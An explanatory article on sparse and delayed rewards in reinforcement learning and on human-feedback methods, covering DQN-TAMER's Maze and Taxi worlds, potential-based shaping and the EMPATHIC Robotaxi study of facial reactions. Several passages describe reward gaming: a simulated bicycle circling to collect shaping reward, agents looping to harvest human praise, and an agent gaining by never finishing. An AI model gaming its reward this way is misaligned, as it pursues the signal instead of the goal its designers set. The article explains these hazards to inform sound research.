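# Simulated benchmark environments for learning from human feedback under sparse rewards

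## Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the task's designers compute from its rules, such as six points for picking up a passenger or minus five for hitting a parked car. Learning goes best when this number changes often. In many tasks it rarely changes, because the designers can recognise success, such as a car reaching its destination, but have no formula for progress towards it. One remedy is human feedback, in which a person watches the program and supplies the judgements missing from the task's rules. Researchers mostly develop such methods in simulated environments, which are small artificial worlds such as a taxi on a grid, a car in a maze or a car in traffic. An environment serves as a benchmark when researchers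 use it to compare several methods.

### How an agent learns from reward

Researchers call the learning program the *agent*. At every step, the simulator gives the agent a description of the current situation, called the *state*. For a taxi on a grid, the state might be the taxi's square and whether a passenger is on board. The agent picks an *action*, such as driving one square north, and the simulator computes the next state and a reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which is usually close to random at the start. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state to an arrival, a crash or a time limit.

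The agent's objective is to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. Most methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every time step of delay.

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use a discounted return, and their simulated taxi earns 6 points for picking up a passenger. If γ is 0.95 and the passenger is ten steps away, those points are worth about 3.59 now, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. At fifty steps they are worth 0.46. A lower discount factor makes the agent more short-sighted. At γ = 0.5, a passenger ten steps away is worth less than 0.01 points.

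Many methods learn a quantity called the *action value*, Q(s,a). It is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a method for learning from live human ratings, give it as

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \,\middle|\, s,a\right]$$

where r₁ is the very next reward, r₂ the one after it, and 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that might happen next. (Their numbering leaves the very next reward undiscounted, so the passenger ten steps away would come to 3.78. Nothing of substance hangs on this.) With accurate action values the agent only has to take whichever action has the highest one.

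Learning the values is the hard part. The agent starts with arbitrary guesses, often zero, and corrects them as it goes. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, a basic method moves the old guess Q(s,a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted guess for the next action a′. If the old guess, the reward and the next guess are all zero, the old guess doesn't change. The first time a run ends in a reward, only the value of the last action changes. At the next success, the value of the action before it changes too, and so on backwards.

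### Reward that is rare and reward that is late

A task reward is *dense* if it differs from step to step, so that the agent can detect improvement at once. It is *sparse* if it keeps the same uninformative value except at rare events. It is *delayed* if it arrives many steps after the action that earned it.

Sparse and delayed rewards often occur together, as in a task that rewards the agent only when it reaches a goal, and writers tend to conflate them. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), for instance, starts from the common view that feedback in sparse-reward tasks comes late or never, and infers that solving these tasks requires linking actions to rewards over long stretches of time. *MIRA* (2026) defines the two terms separately. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) objects to conflating them, because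 delayed rewards may still depend on actions throughout the task, whereas under sparsity most actions don't affect the outcome at all.

Suppose that one of a thousand levers gives a reward as soon as an agent pulls it. This reward is sparse but not delayed. The agent needs luck to find the lever, but once it does, it is clear which action earned the reward. Now suppose that a taxi agent earns points for every move, according to how good the move was, but receives them ten steps late. This reward is delayed but not sparse. The agent receives points constantly, but they arrive after a later move than the one that earned them.

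Sparse rewards alone can make random search fail. Suppose an agent must make ten choices in a row, each with one right option out of three, and is rewarded only if all ten are right. Choosing at random, it succeeds about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tries, and there is a 37% chance that it still hasn't succeeded after that many. Each additional choice triples the number of tries, so twenty choices would take about 3.5 billion. *MIRA* attributes the failure of random exploration to this exponential growth in the number of possible action sequences. If someone marked each choice right or wrong as the agent made it, the agent would need at most three tries per choice, or thirty in all.

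With the basic learning rule above, the agent learns one more choice from each success, starting with the last choice in the sequence, so one success is not enough to learn the full sequence. If the agent remembers perfectly and guesses only where it has learned nothing yet, the second success takes another 19,683 tries on average and the third another 6,561. Learning the full sequence takes an average of 88,572 tries in total, two thirds of which are needed to reach the first success.

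Finding that first success is the problem of *exploration*. Working out afterwards which of the ten choices mattered is *credit assignment*, a problem that Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues separate the two with a standard test task in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door with it and collect a reward behind the door. The agent must first complete the task by chance, which is exploration, and then learn from that run that the key was worth picking up, which is credit assignment. They cite several studies in which widely used algorithms failed to get a reliable learning signal from a handful of isolated successes. In their account, how many successes an algorithm needs before it starts to improve is an open question, and in practice researchers can often tell the two failures apart only by a qualitative reading of the results. Human feedback can help with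 either problem, by steering the agent to its first success or by pointing out which steps deserved the credit, so a higher success rate at the end of training could come from either kind of help.

### Why a cost for every step does not make a reward dense

A sparse reward gives the agent little information about which actions are good. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, showed why it is inadequate to define such a reward as one that is mostly zero. Adding the same constant to every reward in a sparse task makes the reward non-zero at every step, but tells the agent nothing new about which actions are good. A reward equal to minus the distance to the goal is also non-zero almost everywhere, but it helps the agent because it changes with the agent's actions.

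What counts, they argue, is information, and they measure it by asking how far knowledge of the action changes the forecast of the return:

$$I(A;Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here Z is the return, p(Z | s) is the forecast of it from state s, and p(Z | s,a) is the forecast once the action is fixed. D_KL is a standard measure of how far two forecasts differ, and the average is over the situations the agent visits. A task is *information-sparse* if this quantity stays below some small threshold for every policy the agent might start with. In the ten-choice example, under random behaviour, the first choice carries about 0.00003 bits of information about the return (a fair coin toss carries one bit). The last choice carries about 0.92 bits when the other nine are right, but a random agent gets those nine right only once in 19,683 tries. The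 definition refers to starting policies because an agent that already gets nine choices right and guesses the tenth collects the reward in a third of its runs, so for that agent the task is, for practical purposes, no longer sparse.

The argument about constants holds exactly when all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends at the goal, a positive constant rewards the agent for staying away from it. At a discount factor of 0.95, one point per step for ever is worth 20, which is more than a goal worth 6.

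Maze designers use a constant negative reward at each step. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) gives its maze agent −0.01 per step and 1 at the goal, while Zhang and colleagues use −1 and 10. Both rewards are sparse even though they are non-zero at every step. In the *DQN-TAMER* maze an episode may last 1,000 steps, so every failed run totals −10, however close the agent came to the goal. The penalty does separate fast successes from slow ones. A run of 20 steps totals about 0.8 and a run of 200 about −1, so an agent that can already find the goal learns to reach it faster. Before the first success, the penalty contributes very little. It may push an agent whose value estimates start at zero towards actions it has not tried, since the tried ones have acquired a small negative value, but it does not favour any direction.

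### What delay adds

Pignatelli and colleagues describe two ways in which an outcome can be delayed. In the key-and-door task, the early action leads to reward only if the agent then takes several more correct actions. In other tasks, the later actions are irrelevant and the result takes time to appear, which psychologists call delayed reinforcement. Irrelevant actions in between mislead most learning methods, which use closeness in time as a proxy for cause and so reinforce whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived.

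*Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (April 2026) shows the problem of delayed rewards outside toy tasks. A learned model decides which parts of a robot's growing map to prune, and the robot continues exploring with what is left. Performance depends mainly on how much of the environment the robot has covered by the end, but each pruning decision comes many steps before that total is known. The study therefore added small intermediate rewards for the knowledge gained right after each decision. It reports that these rewards did not fully solve the problem, but that the model could not learn a value function without them.

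Adding an extra reward for progress is called *reward shaping*. A known danger is that the agent may pursue the extra reward instead of the real goal, as when a chess agent that earns points for capturing pieces learns to capture them and lose the game. Reward shaping also requires a formula for progress, and rewards are often sparse because nobody has one. Much of the appeal of human feedback is that a person can recognise progress without writing a formula for it. Sparse reward remains an open problem, and *SpikeCredit*, a September 2026 paper on credit assignment, still treats it as a fundamental challenge for the field.

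### What a person can supply

*Evaluative feedback* is a judgement of how good the agent's recent behaviour was. It can be as crude as a good-or-bad signal, which Arakawa and colleagues chose because people find it difficult to give fine-grained scores. Zhang and colleagues instead had people give a graded rating at every step by hovering a mouse over a window, reasoning that buttons lose the values in between.

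*Implicit feedback* is the information in reactions not meant as teaching, such as a smile, a wince or a faster pulse. Cui and colleagues filmed people watching their taxi task, Robotaxi, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. Such feedback requires no extra work from the person, but the researchers expect it to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret.

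In a *takeover*, a person seizes control from the agent for a few steps and then hands it back, as human drivers do in experiments with the driving simulator MetaDrive. The agent gets an example of what to do and can also treat the timing of the takeover as evidence that something was going wrong. The person must be able to do the task, however. Zhang and colleagues note that this is true of demonstrations and partial corrections in general, but that people without that skill can often still judge which of two attempts was better.

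A *preference* is a choice between two recorded clips of behaviour. Preferences are especially useful under sparse rewards because two failed runs may receive the same task reward even when an observer can see that one came closer to succeeding. But a preference covers a whole clip, so the learning algorithm must still assign credit within it, and collecting many comparisons of recordings rules out real-time guidance.

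Researchers also have to decide what a rating means. Deep TAMER, an earlier method that Arakawa and colleagues built on and Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, treats a rating as a judgment of the action. The agent learns to predict the person's rating and takes the action with the highest prediction, without summing anything over time. The person therefore has to judge where each action leads, for example by approving of a left turn because it heads toward the goal. If the person is right, the agent doesn't have to learn from a delayed reward. Zhang and colleagues instead add the rating to the task reward and let the agent sum the total over time. The task reward still counts, but the problem with positive constants returns, because an agent that receives praise at every step can gain by never finishing.

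Human feedback is meant to help with delayed rewards, but it can itself be sparse, late and wrong. People do not react to every step, and they get tired and leave. They also need time to respond. If someone takes half a second and the agent moves five times a second, the feedback arrives two or three steps late. An agent that turns the wrong way and immediately corrects itself may then receive "bad" for the correction. Arakawa and colleagues were surprised to find that human feedback could do harm when the learning algorithm treated late signals as immediate. Facial expressions add to the timing problem because observers also react in anticipation, for example by wincing before a crash. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile may express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

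### Why researchers use simulation, and what the task reward is for

The obvious reason to use a simulator is safety, because a real car cannot be allowed to fail 59,049 times. Repeatability matters as much for the science. Modern reinforcement learning results vary a good deal with the random numbers used in training, so Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each result. They could do this because a program stood in for the human observer. Cui and colleagues used real observers, but they could at least fix the agent's behaviour in advance. A simulator can run faster than real time, but a person watching it cannot keep up, so human attention soon becomes the scarce resource.

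A *simulated human* avoids this problem, but the program needs a rule for judging the agent, and experimenters usually write that rule from facts about the task, such as the distance to the goal. In effect, the agent receives a dense reward with added noise and delay. Good results then show that the algorithm can use a signal of that quality, but not whether people produce one.

The remaining advantage is that the simulator can compute the exact task reward at every step, whether or not the agent receives it. Experimenters use this reward in three ways, which are easy to confuse when reading results.

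Researchers may train the agent on the sparse task reward, alone or together with human feedback, as Zhang and colleagues do. Sparsity then causes all the problems described above. If the agent learns only from human feedback, a sparse task reward does not directly harm learning.

Researchers may use the task reward to pay or instruct the human. Cui and colleagues told their observers that their payment would be proportional to the agent's earnings, so that the observers would want what the task rewards. An observer whose payment depends on a few events may react mainly to those events, which would make the feedback sparse too. The same group also labelled the video recordings with the task reward to train a network that predicts reward from faces. This is close to training the agent on the task reward, because the agent can later learn from the network's predictions without receiving any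 task reward itself.

Researchers also use the sparse reward, or a success rate derived from it, to score the result. If each episode yields only success or failure, 100 test episodes can measure a true success rate of 50% only to within about ten percentage points, and a five-point gap between two methods may be due to chance. Comparisons with an agent trained on sparse reward alone are also hard to interpret, because an agent with human feedback has more information to learn from, and part of its lead may come from that information rather than from the method. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared their agents, in two of their three tasks, with one trained on a dense reward that they designed by hand and delivered without noise or delay. They treat its performance as an upper bound on what their human-guided agents could reach.

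## Maze and Taxi: a simulated human who is late, inconsistent and leaves early

In 2018, Arakawa and colleagues studied how an agent should learn from a person who responds late, misses much of what happens and eventually leaves. They used two small grid worlds, Maze and Taxi, and simulated the person with a program. Their method, DQN-TAMER, learns separately from the task reward and human feedback, and relies less on the feedback as training goes on.

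### The two grid worlds

In Maze, the agent has to reach a goal square. In Taxi, it has to pick up a passenger from one of four marked squares and drop them off at another.

| | Maze | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 by 8, with walls | 5 by 5, with walls |
| Start | 5 steps from the goal | random |
| Actions | north, east, south, west | the same four, pick up, drop off |
| Every step | −0.01 | −1 |
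| Success | +1 at the goal | +20 for a drop-off at the right place |
| Mistakes | no extra penalty | −10 for a wrong drop-off, −10 for a wrong pick-up |
| Step limit | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The Maze reward is sparse, but not severely. On an open 8 by 8 grid, an agent that moves at random takes at most a few hundred steps on average to reach a goal five steps away, and an episode allows 1,000. Inner walls change that number, but an agent without help should still find the goal within its first few episodes. Maze therefore mainly tests how fast an agent learns, which is what the researchers intended to measure.

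Taxi is harder. The only positive reward is 20 points for the final drop-off, so even a correct pick-up goes unrewarded. The agent loses 10 points for each wrong pick-up or drop-off, and if it acts at random, it makes so many of them that it loses about 4 points per step. It can learn from these penalties to avoid picking up anywhere, and then it never earns the 20 points. The best direction from a given square can also change during an episode, for example from north while the taxi is empty to south once the passenger is on board.

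The Taxi agent observes only its own coordinates and whether it is carrying the passenger. Because it does not observe the passenger's pickup location or destination, it can learn the task only if both stay the same throughout a training run. The researchers used ten sets of initial conditions with three runs each, which suggests that both were fixed within each run. The Maze agent observes either its coordinates or only the eight squares around it, depending on the version. In the second version, two open squares on opposite sides of the goal look identical although they require opposite moves.

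### The simulated human

The simulated human compares the agent's *Manhattan distance* to its target (the number of rows plus columns between them, ignoring walls) before and after each move. It sends +1 if the distance has shrunk and −1 otherwise. In Taxi, the target is the passenger until the pick-up and the destination afterwards. Taken literally, this rule gives −1 even for a correct pick-up or drop-off, because neither brings the taxi closer to its target.

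Arakawa and colleagues then degraded the signal in ways they expected of real people. Signals arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. Some signals never arrived. The researchers also compared a high rate of feedback with a low one. In further experiments, the simulated human left permanently after 30 episodes.

### Learning to predict what the person would say

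DQN-TAMER builds on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). Like its successor Deep TAMER, TAMER learns to predict the trainer's ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction, written H(s,a) for action a in state s. When the trainer gives no signal, the algorithm changes nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left.

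The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes this as reward replacement because the agent maximizes predicted feedback instead of a task reward. In the 2009 experiments, agents trained this way improved quickly, but their final performance was limited. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game these agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while none of the programs Knox and Stone listed for comparison had passed 5. Some of those programs later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Knox and Stone proposed combining the two approaches by relying on the person early in training and on the task reward later.

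Their version of H was a linear model, a weighted sum of hand-picked features, which is too simple for raw images. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues replaced it with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Because people gave only about one signal per 25 time steps, they also stored every signal and trained on it repeatedly. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and six of the agents bowled better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in that time, and earlier published results report that they fail even with 50 to 100 million steps of training. Warnell and colleagues suspect that the game's sparse reward is the cause.

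### Which move does a signal refer to?

A person who presses a button does not say which action they mean. TAMER handles this with an assumed distribution f of human reaction times. If a time step began tᵢ seconds before the button press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the person was reacting to that step. One of Knox and Stone's tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step receives no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The step before it receives 25%, and the two before that receive 37.5% each.

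The choice of f can matter a great deal. In Bowling, people tended to wait to give feedback until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues compared a wide window, in which all delays up to 4 seconds were equally likely, with a curve suggested by Knox and Stone that peaks at around 0.3 seconds. The wide window assigns about 54% of the credit to delays of 2 to 4 seconds, compared with about 1% for the curve. Agents trained with the wide window scored higher, but the study was small, with nine trainers in one group and eight in the other.

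For Maze and Taxi, Arakawa and colleagues deliberately gave the learning algorithm a wrong delay distribution, since nobody knows a real person's delays exactly. This distribution makes delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps equally likely, so each signal counts equally for the last three actions. If the human judges every move and the agent scores each action by the average of the signals credited to it, some of those signals are really about neighbouring moves. The table shows the effect of this error as each move's share of the score, in rounded percentages.

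| How the algorithm assigns a signal | Two moves earlier | One move earlier | The action itself | One move later | Two moves later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the newest action | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Equally to the last three actions | 3% | 23% | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| By the true delay probabilities | 3% | 24% | 46% | 24% | 3% |

If the algorithm assigns every signal to the newest action, the previous move counts twice as much as the action itself. Suppose an agent makes one wrong move in a series of good ones and corrects it at once. The correction then scores −0.2 on average (0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1), so every action the agent has not yet tried there looks better, because untried actions start at 0. With equal shares the correction scores +0.53, almost the same as the +0.52 it would get if the algorithm used the true delays. The error in the first case wastes time but need not be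 permanent, because a second wrong move in the same place would score −0.8, and the agent would eventually return to the correction.

Equal shares also weaken the contrast between right and wrong moves. The original wrong move, with good neighbours on both sides, scores +0.33. A right move in the same place would still score higher, at +1, but the contrast is a third of what it would be without delay. The true distribution would leave 46% of the contrast. An algorithm with equal shares therefore needs more signals to reach the same confidence.

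### How DQN-TAMER combines the two signals

A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, is a neural network that learns action values from the task reward. DQN-TAMER trains such a network for Q and a Deep TAMER network for H, each on its own data, and combines them only when choosing an action:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\left[\alpha_q\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,H(s,a)\right]$$

Both weights, α_h and α_q, start at 1. The algorithm multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and to 0.01 after about 46,000. The agent is an ordinary DQN agent if α_h is zero and a Deep TAMER agent if α_q is zero.

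These weights make the agent rely on the human more in Maze than in Taxi, because Maze's task rewards are smaller. Assume that both networks are accurate and that there is no discounting. In Maze, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route, which lowers Q by 0.02, while H differs by 2 between a good move and a bad one. When Q and H disagree, H determines the action until α_h drops below 0.01. In Taxi, the same detour lowers Q by 2, so Q and H have equal influence from the start. Discounting and delay both make the switch from H to Q happen earlier in Maze, but H still dominates there for tens of thousands of steps.

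Q and H disagree where walls force a detour. If a wall lies directly between the agent and the goal, moving into the wall scores −1 because the distance to the goal stays the same, and stepping sideways or back scores −1 because the distance grows. If the agent steps back anyway, the human rewards it for returning to the wall. An agent that follows H alone can remain stuck there indefinitely. DQN-TAMER can get out because Q learns the way round and eventually outweighs H.

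### When extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Arakawa and colleagues also included naive reward shaping in their comparison. This simpler method adds each signal from the same simulated human to the task reward and trains one DQN on the sum.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the known danger of such extra rewards with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each step costs 1 point and the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal and subtracts nothing for moves away, the bicycle earns more by riding in circles than by arriving. A simulated bicycle did this in a 1998 experiment, circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

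Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that are safe. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The reason is visible when the extra rewards of an episode are added up. Every potential after the first appears twice, with opposite signs, so that over T steps only the two ends remain:

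$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has potential zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does in between. A bicycle that rides in a circle loses the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again. The optimal Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s), so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount and keep their order. The condition is also necessary, since any other extra reward that depends only on the transition changes the best policy for some task.

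The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, but not how fast the agent learns it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its Q-values. Shaping therefore has the same benefit as a good first guess. If every action value in Maze starts at minus the distance to the goal, the agent only has to try each move once to learn which direction is better.

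The simulated human's signal nearly satisfies the theorem. If Φ(s) is minus the Manhattan distance and γ is 1, F is +1 for a step closer and −1 for a step away, which matches the human's signal. When the distance does not change, as when the agent bumps into a wall, F is 0 but the human sends −1. If the human reacted to every move, the signals in a successful Maze run would add up to 5, the starting distance, minus the number of bumps. This difference is harmless in Maze because the best policy never bumps into walls. In Taxi, the human also sends −1 for the pick-up and the drop-off that every success requires, but the 20 points for a delivery easily outweigh that.

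With γ at 1, delay does not change the total either, except for signals that have not arrived when the episode ends. But each signal arrives at a later step, so the reward for a move depends partly on the previous move. The state does not record that move, which makes Q harder to learn. By the formula above, shaping also raises the action values at five steps from the goal from about 1 to about 6, and the network has to unlearn the difference once the human leaves and the feedback stops. DQN-TAMER avoids this because human signals never enter Q.

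### What the experiments found

Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN, DQN with naive shaping, Deep TAMER and DQN-TAMER using learning curves, each a trimmed average over 30 runs. In Maze, they tested high and low feedback rates, each with and without delay. Naive shaping learned faster than plain DQN when feedback was immediate, but only about as well when it was delayed. These Maze results show only that late feedback stops helping, which is milder than the harm described elsewhere in the paper.

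Less frequent feedback slowed every method that used feedback, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the human left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, as expected of an agent that learns only from human feedback. DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task reward and outperformed the other methods in both versions of Maze and in Taxi.

The comparison does not show which part of DQN-TAMER accounts for its advantage. Naive shaping assigns each signal to the newest step and mixes it into the task reward, while DQN-TAMER spreads each signal over three steps and keeps it separate from the reward. The study did not include a DQN with shaping that also spread the signals, which would have separated the two effects. The test of a wrong delay distribution was also mild, because the true delays all fell within the assumed window. If people had reacted after four or five steps, DQN-TAMER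 would have assigned every signal to the wrong moves.

In a demonstration with a real person, Arakawa and colleagues had a small robot car navigate a physical maze while a camera filmed the person's face. A neural network sorted the expressions into eight categories. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The network got the sign wrong in around 15% of cases, but the researchers report that the robot still learned well.

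If these errors are random, flipping 15% of the signs reduces the average signal to 70% of its strength (0.85 − 0.15) but doesn't change its direction, so the result is plausible. A network that regularly mistook one person's look of concentration for anger would be a bigger problem, because more data would not average out the error. The evidence is a video of the learning process, with no comparison run without the faces.

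### What a distance rule leaves out

The simulated human is worse than a real one in one respect, since a real person can see the walls and would approve of a detour. It is easier to learn from in most other respects, because its judgement of a given move never changes, its delays and omissions don't depend on what the agent is doing, and it stops giving feedback at a set time.

Real people's standards shift over time. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers expect more as the agent improves and stop approving of moves they approved of earlier. The 2026 survey on reward shaping treats it as established that feedback depends on the agent's current policy. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from live ratings, therefore compares ratings only with others given shortly before or after. A fixed H(s,a) cannot represent these shifts, and a store of old signals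 preserves judgements the person may have abandoned.

People also tend to praise more than they criticize. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, traced the positive circuits problem to this habit. In this problem, an agent that adds up human reward over time learns to go round in loops. If the simulated human misses good and bad moves equally often, the feedback for a step forward and a step back still cancels out on average. But if it praised 60% of good moves and criticized only 30% of bad ones, a naively shaped agent in Maze would get 0.28 points for each step forward and back, after step costs. That is about 140 points over a full episode, compared with about 4 for going straight to the goal. TAMER protects against this by not adding up future feedback. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examined how the bias towards praise relates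 to a robot's appearance.

People also don't stop giving feedback at random. Most of the Tetris trainers in 2009 had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. When a trainer stops for that reason, the model of their wishes is finished, whereas a bored trainer may stop before the agent has reached the difficult parts of the task. Ending feedback after a fixed 30 episodes simulates neither kind of departure.

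The reasons for delay are perhaps the largest omission. The Bowling trainers waited because they wanted to see the result. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed something similar in October 2026 with people who supervised an agent in a driving simulator and took over when it made mistakes. Some takeovers came late because the person did not react in time, others because the person noticed a small mistake and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Such delays are longest when the mistake is small or the person trusts the agent, so they carry information about the agent's behaviour, unlike the delays in Maze and Taxi.

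### Later tests of late and irregular feedback

Researchers still use fixed credit windows and simulated humans. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) had a person judge recorded runs of a navigation task and assigned each signal to the preceding 600 milliseconds. Research on live feedback in the game-like tasks Find Treasure and hide-and-seek also assumes one fixed delay. For three simulated walking and swimming tasks, Poole and Lee used a program to generate the feedback.

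*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) deals with random delays in signals from the environment itself. It converts them into a constant delay, so that existing methods for constant delays apply. This approach is difficult to transfer to button presses because a late sensor reading can come with a time stamp, whereas a press shows when the person reacted but not what they reacted to.

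Zhu and colleagues measured how late intervention affects learning in Humanoid, where a simulated body has to walk. A program took over whenever the agent's accumulated errors exceeded a threshold, and a higher threshold meant later takeovers. Late takeovers teach the agent to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. With data sets of equal size, the average return fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones.

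They also tested real people on simulated roads, using a method that allows the delay to vary. They asked the person to grade each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that could no longer be avoided, and trained a model to identify which earlier actions were at fault. Treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad had worked poorly, because many of those steps were fine. On a simulated highway, agents trained this way with the person's grades drove an average of 928 distance units before crashing or running out of time, compared with 510 for agents trained only to imitate the takeovers. The average dropped to 706 when the researchers replaced the person's grades with the level of lateness they had requested in advance. At an intersection where other cars often blocked the road, the method reduced crashes slightly but did not raise the share of completed turns.

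## Robotaxi: learning from the faces of people watching a simulated taxi

Arakawa and colleagues demonstrated a robot car that treated every happy face as +1, a rule its designers fixed in advance. In 2020, Cui and colleagues tried to learn the meaning of faces from data. Their method, EMPATHIC, trains a neural network to infer the simulated taxi's rewards from the filmed reactions of people watching Robotaxi. An agent then learns from the network's estimates. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously tried to learn from people who had not been told to teach or react.

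### The grid and its rewards

The taxi drives on an 8 by 8 grid. At each step it keeps its direction, turns left or turns right, but at the edge of the map it must turn towards the side with more room. The grid starts with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. The taxi earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car, and gets 0 for everything else. An object disappears when the taxi drives onto it, and another of the same type appears on a random free square two steps later. Crashes don't end the episode, which lasts 200 steps.

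The reward is zero on most steps, but nonzero rewards are more frequent than in many sparse tasks. On a grid of this size, the nearer of two randomly placed objects is about four squares away on average. A taxi that always heads for some object should therefore hit one roughly every five steps, or about 40 times per episode. The rewards for the three object types sum to zero, so a taxi that hits each type equally often gets zero reward on average.

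### Getting people to react

People with no stake in a simulated taxi have little reason to react visibly when it crashes, so Cui and colleagues gave each of their 17 participants $12 in poker chips. Participants paid $4 in chips to lease a taxi for each of three episodes, and the taxi earned or lost one dollar for every point. The experimenters added or removed chips after each episode, and participants exchanged their final chips for a gift card. The researchers speculated that chips would make gains and losses more tangible and so provoke stronger reactions.

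Participants also chose which vehicle to lease. The choice changed only the vehicle's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make people care more about the result. Before the first lease, each participant drove a taxi in a practice session so that they wouldn't still be learning the rules while they watched, which would have changed their reactions for reasons unrelated to the taxi's driving.

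The researchers deliberately made the taxi drive badly. It switched among three plans, each close to optimal for a different set of rewards. One targeted passengers, one treated roadblocks as worth 6 points, and one treated parked cars as worth 6 points. The taxi picked a plan at random at the start and after every object it hit. At each step it also had a 10% chance of picking again, possibly choosing the same plan. On a five-step trip, it had about a 29% chance of changing its target at least once. The researchers expected people to react more when a taxi that seemed to have a plan suddenly abandoned it.

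The taxi's bad driving was also useful because it gave the network examples of how people look when they lose money. A taxi that drove well would have picked up passengers and rarely hit anything, so there would have been few such examples.

This setup makes facial reactions easier to interpret. The participants were mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20, and they sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch. The researchers note that people in everyday settings often attend to their own tasks, so a system would first have to work out whether a reaction concerned the agent.

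### From a face to three probabilities

Cui and colleagues call their trained network a *reaction mapping*. It works in four steps.

1. A camera records 30 images per second. OpenFace 2.0, an open-source program for analysing faces, estimates the position of the head and the activity of *facial action units*, a standard set of small muscle movements such as lowering the brow.
2. The software subtracts a running average from the head position, so that it matters less where the person sits. A Fourier transform over the last 50 frames then measures how fast and how strongly the head is moving back and forth, which helps to detect nods and shakes.
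3. The software merges groups of consecutive frames and keeps the highest value of each feature, so that a brief twitch is not lost.
4. The network receives 13 merged frames, starting at the moment of an event. It outputs the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.

The researchers gave the network no information about the grid or the taxi's actions so that the same network could later be used in other tasks.

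During training, the simulator supplied the correct reward for each event. The training objective also penalized the network for predicting a reward with the wrong sign, so mistaking a parked car for a passenger drew a larger penalty than mistaking it for a roadblock. A further term trained the network to predict gestures that two of the researchers had marked by hand in the videos, which helped it find useful features in only 51 episodes of data. The full version had a lower average test error than versions that used only the face or only the head. A larger network that worked directly from the images learned only how common each reward was.

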